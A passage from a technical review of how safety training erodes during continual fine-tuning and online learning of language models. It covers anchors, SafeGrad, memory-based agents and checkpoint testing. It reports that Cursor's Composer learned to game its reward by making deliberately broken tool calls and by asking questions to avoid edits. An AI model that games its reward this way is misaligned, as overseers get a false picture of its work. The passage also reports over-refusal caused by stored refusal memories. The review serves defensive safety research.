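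$$\tfrac{4}{2}w^2 + \tfrac{n}{2}(w-1)^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad w_n = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

The method in the last row of the table moves the anchor and averages the importance over all tasks so far, as Aljundi and colleagues do. This row assumes their importance measure equals the curvature.

| Rule | $w$ after 1 task | After 5 tasks | After 10 tasks | Safety loss after 10 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
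| Fixed anchor | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Exact Bayesian accumulation | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| Moving anchor, importance stays at 4 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
| Moving anchor, averaged importance | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.96 |

For comparison, a model that forgot safety completely would have $w = 1$ and a safety loss of 2. After one task, the four rules give the same result, so an experiment with a single round of fine-tuning can't distinguish them.

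The Bayesian result isn't an error. Adel describes the main goal of continual learning as minimising the expected loss summed over all the tasks, and $n/(n+4)$ does this exactly. The standard overall score is an average too:

$$\mathrm{AA}_m = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} A_{m,j}$$

where $A_{m,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after all $m$ tasks. Suppose a model scores 90% on safety and on ten other tasks. If safety fell to 0% and the other ten rose to 99%, the average would still be 90%.

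This is a sensible way to treat eleven equally important digit problems, since gains on some can outweigh a small loss on another. But safety is usually a minimum that the model must meet whatever else it learns. If the model in the example became unsafe above $w = 0.5$, exact Bayesian learning would reach that limit after four tasks, and better performance on the other tasks would not make up for it.

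A developer could keep the Bayesian weight at 0.2 by counting the safety loss $n$ times after $n$ tasks, since $n/(n + 4n) = 0.2$. But the system would then have to treat safety data differently from the rest of the stream, which a strictly task-free method doesn't do.

The fixed anchor protects safety, but it doesn't stop the ten later tasks from interfering with one another, so a developer might use it alongside an ordinary continual-learning method.

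### A fixed set of examples and a fixed reference

The simplest fix for reservoir sampling is to reserve some slots for safety examples and never overwrite them. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did something similar when they mixed the same 500 safety examples into every 5,000 task examples, so that one example in eleven was a safety example throughout training. A developer could keep that ratio in a stream of any length without knowing where one task ends and the next begins.

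The developer can also save a frozen copy of the safety-trained model and penalise changes in its outputs on those examples. A common measure of change is the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. For small changes from the saved weights $\theta_0$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\theta_0} \,\|\, p_\theta) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - \theta_0)^\top F\,(\theta - \theta_0)$$

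where $F$ is the full Fisher information matrix on the safety examples. This is close to the EWC penalty, with an anchor that never moves and without EWC's simplification that weights act independently. For larger changes, the output penalty responds to what the model actually does, whereas the EWC penalty relies on an approximation from the start of training.

Both protections require one boundary, the end of safety training, because the developer has to know which weights to save. After that, they can run indefinitely without another boundary. A reference model that changes, like the one in SafeAnchor, also requires later boundaries.

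Keeping the reference fixed also saves computation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado calculated its outputs on the safety examples once, before training, and reused them throughout.

### SafeGrad

A penalty still allows the model to trade some safety for a better score on the new data. SafeGrad, a method from Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, restricts that trade at every training step. They developed it for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, some of which may be harmful. It starts with a frozen copy of the safe model and a small set of safety examples, and each step works as follows:

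1. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{user}}$ of the loss on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the gradient $g_{\text{align}}$ of the KL divergence from the frozen copy, on a batch of safety examples.
3. If the two gradients conflict, remove the conflicting part of the customer's gradient with A-GEM's projection. Call the result $g'_{\text{user}}$, which is simply $g_{\text{user}}$ if there was no conflict.
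4. Move the weights a small distance along $-(g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}})$, where $\rho$ sets how strongly the model returns to its original behavior on the safety examples.

SafeGrad's safety examples never change, unlike the examples in A-GEM's pool. SafeGrad doesn't use task labels or boundaries at any step, so its procedure stays the same however long training runs.

After the projection, $g'_{\text{user}}$ never conflicts with $g_{\text{align}}$. For a step of size $\eta$, the change in the safety loss is therefore approximately

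$$-\eta\, g_{\text{align}}^\top\left(g'_{\text{user}} + \rho\, g_{\text{align}}\right) \;\le\; -\eta\rho\,\lVert g_{\text{align}}\rVert^2$$

so a small enough step can't raise the loss on the sampled safety examples. Like A-GEM's guarantee, this one ignores the curvature of the loss.

The curvature matters at the first step, when the model and the frozen copy are identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. In the one-weight example with a step size of 0.1 and $\rho = 1$, SafeGrad detects no conflict and the weight moves from 0 to 0.1. The two gradients then conflict, and with only one weight the projection removes the whole task gradient. The weight falls to 0.06 and keeps shrinking towards 0. This model keeps its safety but never learns the task, whereas a large network has other directions in which to learn.

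Those other directions seem plentiful. Yi and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposite. The similarity was 0.02 when the data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of it was harmful, and −0.16 when all of it was. Even at −0.16, the projection would leave 98.7% of the gradient's length.

In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 1,000 examples of sentiment labelling mixed with harmful requests and answers. Each defence that used safety examples had 100. The table shows the share of 1,000 harmful test prompts that the model answered unsafely. Two of the defences rely on a prompt at test time. One uses a secret prompt, and the other uses the ordinary safety prompt that Lyu and colleagues left out of fine-tuning.

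| Method | ASR, 5% harmful data | ASR, 25% harmful data | Average sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.8% | 94.3% |
| Safety examples mixed into the data | 3.1% | 37.5% | 94.2% |
| Secret safety prompt | 5.0% | 22.5% | 93.6% |
| Safety prompt only at test time | 3.7% | 19.7% | 93.4% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.2% | 93.7% |

Mixing in safety examples worked as well as SafeGrad when there was little harmful data, but only SafeGrad kept the attack success rate low when there was more. Averaged over five proportions of harmful data, SafeGrad reduced the rate from 53.1% to 2.9% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 45.5% to 5.8% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

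SafeGrad needed very few examples when it matched the frozen copy's outputs. With ten, the ASR was 4.6%, compared with 31.5% when it trained on written safe answers instead. So the five examples left in the reservoir might be more useful than they seem, if the system always used them and matched a safe model's outputs. But in an ordinary reservoir, they are mixed with 495 others.

Part of the benefit comes from the projection itself. When 20% of the data was harmful, the version of SafeGrad with written answers had an ASR of 11.7%, compared with 32.7% for ordinary mixing. Matching reduced it further, to 4.4%. The version with written answers used about twice as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, and the full method used almost four times as much, partly because it runs the frozen copy during training.

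### SafeGrad on harmless data

The main results all come from data that contained harmful examples, so they don't show how well SafeGrad preserves safety when the data is harmless. In that case, a cosine similarity of 0.02 means the projection would do little on average, so most of the protection would have to come from the pull towards the frozen copy.

One possible reason harmless training erodes safety, even though the gradients don't conflict on average, is that they conflict at some steps. Curvature is another possible explanation, as in the first step of the one-weight example. The choice of data may matter too. Yi and colleagues used sentiment labelling unless they stated otherwise, so the 0.02 probably comes from that task. In the experiments by Alssum and colleagues, plain fine-tuning on sentiment left a far lower ASR than plain fine-tuning on maths.

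The best evidence on harmless data comes from three-domain tests by Guo and colleagues, in which SafeGrad recovered half of the safety score that plain LoRA lost on Llama-2. They recomputed SafeGrad's alignment gradient for each domain, but it isn't clear whether they kept the same frozen reference copy throughout. If they replaced it for each domain, the test understates how well a fixed reference can preserve safety.

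SafeGrad's own tests may overstate how well it preserves safety. The safety examples, the harmful training data and the test prompts all came from versions of one collection, BeaverTails, so the model was tested on requests similar to its safety examples. Yi and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal.

### Safety constraints in simulated robots

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error, offers a more explicit way to treat safety as a requirement. The agent receives a reward for doing its task and a separate cost for unsafe behavior. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combine this with continual learning. In simplified notation, while the agent learns task $\tau$, its behavior $\pi$ should satisfy

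$$R_k(\pi) \ge R_k(\pi_k^*) - \epsilon \quad \text{for every earlier task } k$$

$$C_k(\pi) \le d_k \quad \text{for every earlier task } k \text{ and for } \tau$$

Here $R_k$ is the expected reward on task $k$, $\pi_k^*$ is the best behavior the agent learned for it, $C_k$ is the expected cost and $d_k$ is a fixed limit on that cost. The reward condition allows the agent to do slightly worse on a task than it did before. The cost condition applies the same limit however the agent performed earlier, and it already covers the task the agent is still learning.

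In one test, Coursey and colleagues used a simulated robot arm that closes a tap, pushes a button and shuts a drawer, with a coffee mug in the way. They measured safety by how far the mug tilted. They trained the arm with constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard method that takes the limit on tilt into account in every update. The tilt rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same. It rose again when the arm later returned to the button.

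The researchers interpret this as forgetting, but the first rise might have happened because the arm hadn't yet learned how to reach the button without hitting the mug. That explanation is less convincing for the second rise. Either way, applying a constraint throughout training didn't prevent temporary violations.

In a second test, a simulated running robot must stay below a speed limit while it loses and regains its legs. All the methods in the table except CPO build on PPO, a common training algorithm. Normalised forgetting is the reward lost on returning to a task, as a share of the reward gained in learning it.

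| Method | Final reward | Normalised forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| EWC with extra protection for low-cost behavior | 2,067 | 0.221 | 6,294 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| EWC with cost subtracted from the reward (Safe EWC) | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

EWC alone barely reduced the cost, because it protects what the agent has learned, and the agent had not learned from its reward to respect the speed limit. In the third row, Coursey and colleagues divided each sample's contribution to the Fisher information by one plus its cost, so that EWC would protect the weights behind safe actions more strongly. This hardly helped either. In the last row, they subtracted five times the cost from the reward at every step, which brought a large improvement.

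The benefit therefore seems to come mainly from a constant safety signal. EWC's contribution is unclear because the researchers didn't test the same cost penalty without EWC. The penalty also made the agent too cautious on the harder task. Safe EWC's average cost on the robot arm was about a third of CPO's, but it succeeded only 14% of the time, compared with 85% for CPO. The costs varied widely from run to run.

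Coursey and colleagues also tried adding the cost to the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. The results were identical, to the last digit, to those of EWC without any safety penalty. The researchers suggest that the cost term was too weak, but it seems more likely that the recorded cost was a number with no gradient, so adding it to the loss didn't change the updates.

In these experiments, the mug is on the table in every task, so the robot can observe how safe its behavior is at every step. Fine-tuning a language model on a maths dataset provides no such information, so a fixed set of safety examples has to supply it.

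The experiments also give the agent the task boundaries. Coursey and colleagues leave the effect of imperfect task detection open, but they expect subtle changes to be easier to handle because they require less adaptation. That may be true for robots, but the Python experiment shows that safety in language models can erode a lot when the task hardly changes.

### Problems with a fixed reference

The tests of logit matching showed that a fixed reference also preserves the original model's faults. This happened with Mistral even though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado filled the harmful part of their safety buffer only with prompts that the original model had refused. On three collections of harmful requests besides HarmBench, Mistral's ASR stayed within six points of its starting value. Choosing good examples was therefore not enough to make a poor reference safe. A developer who wants a safe model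 has to finish safety training before saving the reference copy.

Another option, the gradient filter in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, doesn't use a reference. It removes examples that tend to push a model back towards its pre-trained behavior. But it doesn't correct drift that has already happened, so small losses could still add up over a long stream.

A fixed reference also resists changes that the developer wants, such as letting a model answer ordinary questions about drug doses. In the one-weight example, if the new policy's loss is lowest at 0.5 and has a curvature of 1, the fixed anchor holds the weight at 0.1, and SafeGrad would hold it close to 0. To change the policy, the developer has to revise the safety examples, train and test the model under the new policy, and save a new reference. This creates another boundary, but it marks a policy change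 that the developer knows about, and it can come in the middle of a task.

New skills are harder because the old reference has no safe behavior to copy for a tool it never used. The definition by Coursey and colleagues gives every task its own cost function and limit. The mug's tilt works as the cost in all three of the robot arm's tasks, but for a language-model agent, someone would have to define a cost for each new skill before any method could enforce a limit on that cost.

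## Can developers impose boundaries on continuous training, and does it matter where they fall?

Most deployed language models have clear training boundaries, because developers don't train them while people are using them. A developer trains a version, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it. A fine-tuning job also has a start, an end and a final checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights). *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, explains that a safety test of such a model stays valid until the next update.

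Providers often update a model without changing the model's name, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), so users may not notice the update. But the provider knows when it made the change, so it can still run any step that needs a boundary.

### Systems that learn during use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains two of its models on live user traffic. One of them, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describes how the company trains it on which suggestions users accept. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected reward for showing it is

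$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

This kind of reinforcement learning requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next update. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding model. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from user interactions, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the weights. It then runs evaluations and releases the new checkpoint if it finds no significant regressions. A cycle takes about five hours, so 30 days could produce 144 checkpoints.

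These two models therefore have more boundaries than an ordinary model, but the boundaries follow a schedule rather than changes in the data. A single round may include many programming languages and kinds of request, and the next may include much the same ones.

Other systems change without a new release. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a research model that keeps training on the text it is reading, compressing that text into its weights. If the system discarded those changes after each document, it would start the next one from weights the developer had tested. Otherwise, the changes would accumulate from one document to the next.

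Some agents learn without changing their weights. They write notes about completed tasks to a memory and retrieve the relevant ones later. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts this as continual learning too, because the system improves with experience even though it stores that experience outside the model.

| System | When the weights change | Natural moment for a safety test |
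|---|---|---|
| Numbered release or fine-tuning job | Before release | Before release |
| Cursor Tab | Every 1.5 to 2 hours | Between rounds |
| Composer | As often as every five hours | Before each checkpoint's release |
| Test-time training | While the model reads | None |
| Agent with a growing memory | Never | None |

### Safety erosion with fixed weights

Memory can weaken safety even when it contains nothing harmful. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let web agents build up a memory from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. As a control, they replaced the retrieved memories with longer system instructions to keep the prompt the same length.

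| Model | ASR without memory | ASR with memory | ASR with longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Most of the increase therefore came from the content of the memories rather than the length of the prompt. The memories describe how to complete tasks and contain little about when to stop. In a separate experiment with a memory built in advance, the attack success rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. An increase in all 21 cases is hard to explain as noise, although a five-point difference for one model could be.

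Restoring a checkpoint of the weights can't undo this kind of erosion, because the weights never changed. The developer has to save copies of the memory instead. Memory is easier to repair than weights in one respect, because a developer can delete a harmful document. But here each memory was harmless on its own, so there was no obvious entry to delete.

Zhao and colleagues also tested agents that encountered harmful tasks while building their memories. Memories of refusing those tasks reduced the harm but also made the agents refuse harmless requests, much as replaying refusals did for Mistral.

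### What a scheduled checkpoint restores

If training has no natural boundaries, a developer can create them, for example by saving the weights and testing safety every thousand steps. If a test fails, the developer can return to an earlier version. The developer can also use these points to measure which weights matter, save an anchor or freeze a reference model. Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, note that a task boundary can signal when a system should consolidate what it has learned, and a timer can do the same.

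A timer can also go off at a bad moment, which affects EWC in the same way as an early or late boundary signal. A developer can avoid anchoring the model to eroded safety behavior by using the scheduled checkpoints for ordinary skills and keeping a fixed safety reference from the end of safety training.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint has drawbacks too. The model loses the useful things it learned since then, and the developer can't tell from the failed test which of the billions of tokens caused the problem. In a system like Tab's, the developer can't simply reuse the latest data, because it came from the version that failed.

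Scheduled checkpoints don't provide safety examples for new skills. Suppose a coding model learns from its users how to move a company's database to a new server. The next checkpoint will contain that skill, but the old safety tests won't show whether the model makes a backup first. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing every update on a permanent set of requests and on a fresh set that reflects changed conditions. The fresh set could reveal that the model skips the backup, but only if someone thought to include a database move.

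Checkpoints also don't show what happens between tests. Meinert and colleagues describe a "stability gap", in which performance on earlier tasks drops sharply when the data changes and later recovers. If safety behavior dropped in this way, tests before the drop and after the recovery would not detect it. How much this matters depends on which version people are using. Composer's users receive only checkpoints that have passed Cursor's evaluations, so a temporary problem during training never reaches them. A model that trains while it reads, or an agent that updates its memory after every task, has no such evaluation between an update and its use.

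### What to test at each checkpoint

In its account, Cursor doesn't mention safety tests among its evaluations, and training on user feedback could plausibly weaken refusals. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives a hypothetical example of a coding assistant whose users object when it refuses. Most of them have legitimate reasons, so a model trained to satisfy them would gradually learn to give in. However, Hou and colleagues report that training on a model's own recent outputs tends to cause less forgetting than training on data from other sources. Neither the example nor this finding shows whether Composer's refusals have changed.

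Composer did learn other behavior that Cursor didn't want. The training system initially discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on tasks where it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues say that editing rates would have fallen steeply if they hadn't noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

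*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes tests on two models, of 8 and 9 billion parameters, fine-tuned on medical advice with different shares of subtly harmful answers. The tests covered several kinds of behavior, including compliance with harmful requests and acceptance of human oversight. The drift was concentrated in a few of these, so an overall score would have missed it.

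Even the attack success rate can hide changes. *RADE* suggests also measuring how often two consecutive versions handle the same request differently:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[g_t(x) \ne g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is what version $t$ does with request $x$, such as answering it, declining it or passing it to a person. Suppose that out of 200 harmful requests, a new version answers six that the old one refused and refuses six that the old one answered harmfully. The attack success rate is unchanged, but $D$ is 6%, so the developer knows to look at those 12 requests. $D$ can't detect a change in the content of an answer. If both versions answer a question about drug doses but the new one gives a dangerous dose, $D$ stays at zero.

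The test conditions have to stay the same too. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that safety changed across the training stages of OLMo 3, a family of open language models. It also finds that turning step-by-step reasoning on or off can affect safety even when the model's weights are the same. A developer who tested one checkpoint with reasoning and the next without it could mistake the effect of the setting for an effect of training. Absolute rates from different automated judges aren't interchangeable either, according to the same paper.

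Frequent testing also creates pressure to pass the tests. If a developer releases only the checkpoints that do well on the same 200 requests, after a hundred rounds the released model may be better at those requests than at others. The fresh set of requests that *RADE* recommends would help expose this.

### The accuracy matrix

The standard measures of forgetting come from an accuracy matrix. Each row shows the model's accuracy on every task so far, measured at the end of one more task. For example:

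| | Accuracy on task 1 | Accuracy on task 2 | Accuracy on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 90% | | |
| After training on task 2 | 95% | 88% | |
| After training on task 3 | 80% | 86% | 92% |

Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal. Task 1 fell from 90% to 80% and task 2 from 88% to 86%, so backward transfer is the average of −10 and −2, or −6 points. Forgetting compares the last row with the best earlier score:

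$$F = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{j=1}^{m-1}\left(\max_{j \le i < m} A_{i,j} - A_{m,j}\right)$$

where $A_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on task $j$ after task $i$, and $m$ is the number of tasks. Task 1 reached 95% before it fell, so forgetting is the average of 15 and 2, or 8.5 points.

Both measures depend on where the experimenter divides the stream. For example, a network could train on a stream of four equal parts with a method that has no access to the divisions. Its score on each part might be 95% just after training on that part, then fall to 60% after training on the next part and stay there.

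If each part counts as a task, forgetting is 35 points. If the first two parts count as one task and the last two as another, the network has already forgotten the first part by the end of the first task, so its accuracy on that task is down to 77.5%. That accuracy then falls to 60%, so forgetting is only 17.5 points. The final network and its average accuracy of 68.75% are the same in both cases.

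Korte and colleagues argue more generally that if the training method doesn't use task boundaries, moving them can't affect the loss or accuracy on any individual example. It can still change the scores for forgetting and backward transfer, because researchers calculate those from the segments. If the method does use the boundaries, as EWC and Learning without Forgetting do, moving them can also change the trained model.

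### Five, ten or 50 tasks from one stream

Korte and colleagues also ran an experiment in which one small network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher's weights move along a fixed path, so the correct answers change gradually. The researchers divided the path into 5, 10 or 50 tasks. The total stayed at 10,000 training examples, so the student received 2,000, 1,000 or 200 per task, and it made ten passes through each task's data. They repeated the experiment with five different starting points for the student.

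With more tasks, the student did worse at the end of training on the parts of the path least like the final task, and better on the parts most like it, even when those parts came early in the stream. In the 50-task version, reversing the task order also reversed the pattern of errors along the path.

The experiment doesn't test the researchers' argument about a cut that the learner never sees, because the cut determined what the student trained on and which examples it saw together. With five tasks, the student trained on examples from five points along the teacher's path, and with 50 tasks, on examples from 50 points. They also reported only the final error on each task, not forgetting or backward transfer. A direct test would train the student once, then calculate the scores under several different cuts.

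### Nine, 30 or 44 days of network traffic

Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, found that the choice of task boundaries had large effects with real data. They used 40 weeks of traffic from a Czech internet provider and trained a model to predict a measure of connection duration ten minutes ahead for 100 addresses. They divided the same stream into tasks of 9, 30 or 44 days, which gave about 31, 9 or 6 tasks. The table shows prediction error and forgetting, both multiplied by 1,000. Forgetting is the increase in error over the best earlier result, so a negative number means the error fell below its earlier best.

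| Method | Error, 9 days | Error, 30 days | Error, 44 days | Forgetting, 9 days | Forgetting, 30 days | Forgetting, 44 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 12.58 | 10.58 | 30.38 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 5.71 |
| Replay | 13.04 | 10.88 | 30.88 | 0.20 | −0.01 | 2.15 |
| EWC | 13.43 | 10.77 | 26.95 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.27 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 12.57 | 10.52 | 27.04 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.54 |

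Plain fine-tuning forgets far more than any other method with 44-day tasks but hardly anything with 30-day tasks, so a researcher who used only 30-day tasks would conclude that protection against forgetting isn't worth the trouble. Replay forgets the most of the four methods with 9-day tasks, but with 44-day tasks it forgets less than half as much as plain fine-tuning.

Part of the difference may come from how Filat and colleagues scaled the data. They divided the values in each task by the largest value in that task's training data, so moving the boundaries also changed the units of the error. They also don't report the spread across repeated training runs. The boundaries affected training as well as scoring, which is why the error of plain fine-tuning changes too. The results therefore show that the choice of boundaries matters in practice, but not how much of the effect comes from scoring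 alone.

Filat and colleagues also propose a way to check a cut before training. For each cut, they measure how much the data differs between neighbouring tasks and between tasks further apart. They then compare two cuts, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, with

$$D_{\text{prof}}(\tau, \sigma) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{pl}}^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{st}}^2}$$

where $D_{\text{pl}}$ is the difference between the cuts in their neighbouring-task comparisons and $D_{\text{st}}$ is the difference in their longer-range comparisons. To see how sensitive a cut is, they move each boundary by up to a day and average the resulting distances.

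The average was 0.12 for 9-day tasks, 0.08 for 30-day tasks and 0.06 for 44-day tasks, though it varied a lot between addresses. So shorter tasks were more sensitive to small shifts. The 44-day cut was the least sensitive but produced the largest errors, so a stable cut isn't necessarily a good one for learning. Filat and colleagues present their measure as a diagnosis and don't claim it can choose the best cut.

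### Safety tests and the position of the cut

A fixed safety test avoids much of this problem. It uses the same harmful requests at every checkpoint and compares the results with the model's score before training began. Neither the requests nor the baseline score depends on how the developer divided the stream. Moving a checkpoint changes only when the developer measures safety, as long as nothing else happens at that point.

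If the developer also moves the anchor at each checkpoint, much as SafeAnchor moves its reference model after each domain, the checkpoint schedule affects safety itself.

The fixed comparison also makes slow erosion easier to detect. Suppose a model initially gives harmful answers to 5% of requests, and each new checkpoint adds 0.1 points. On a random sample of 200 requests, the standard error is

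$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{200}} \approx 1.5 \text{ points}$$

so a developer who compared each checkpoint only with the previous one would see nothing but noise. After 30 checkpoints, or about six days at Composer's fastest pace, the rate would have risen to 8%. A comparison with the original model would have a reasonable chance of detecting that, especially with more than 200 requests.

### How often to check

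A self-published experiment with a toy model illustrates why an interval is hard to choose, though it is weak evidence. Its author trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to perform an ordinary skill and refuse certain inputs. The author then trained it on an unrelated task while a monitor tracked its internal activations and gradients.

The monitor raised an alarm at step 60 in all three runs, after the ordinary skill had failed between steps 10 and 20. Refusal lasted until step 210 in one run, 300 in another and 2,000 in the third. The runs differed only slightly, which suggests that a developer can't predict from one run when refusal will fail in the next.

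The internal signs of erosion were more regular. The gap between the model's scores for refusing and complying halved every 40 to 150 steps while the model continued to refuse. A developer who recorded only whether the model refused would have seen no change until it stopped refusing. Recording the gap as well could give some warning.

The monitor also raised false alarms. It raised an alarm in all three runs where the new task used a different vocabulary, but refusal failed in only one of them before the experiment ended. In the other two, the gap had shrunk but not disappeared.

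These step counts may be a poor guide to real models because the refusal behavior was artificial and eroded slowly. It outlasted the ordinary skill, probably because its gradients were about 300 times smaller. In a real chat model, refusal might fail as quickly as the skill did.

Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that evenly spaced tests may be inefficient. They tested some agents every 20 steps as the agents' memories grew. The attack success rate rose sharply at first and then stayed high, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Early tests would therefore have been the most useful. A developer can easily schedule them when first turning on an agent's memory. With live traffic, the developer would have to know when the data had changed, which scheduled checkpoints were supposed to make unnecessary.

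More frequent tests also produce more false alarms. If a safe model has a 1% chance of failing each test, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 144 tests is

$$1 - 0.99^{144} \approx 76\%$$

A developer who tests every five hours should therefore expect a false alarm in most months. Repeating a failed test on new requests would use less compute than discarding the checkpoint each time.

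A developer could also run a full test whenever the model has drifted too far. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, with an automatic new evaluation if it moves beyond that distance. It says nobody has fully developed this idea. One possible measure is the KL divergence from the frozen safety-trained model on a fixed set of safety examples, which takes little enough compute to measure often. But it wouldn't cover new skills, which would still need scheduled tests.
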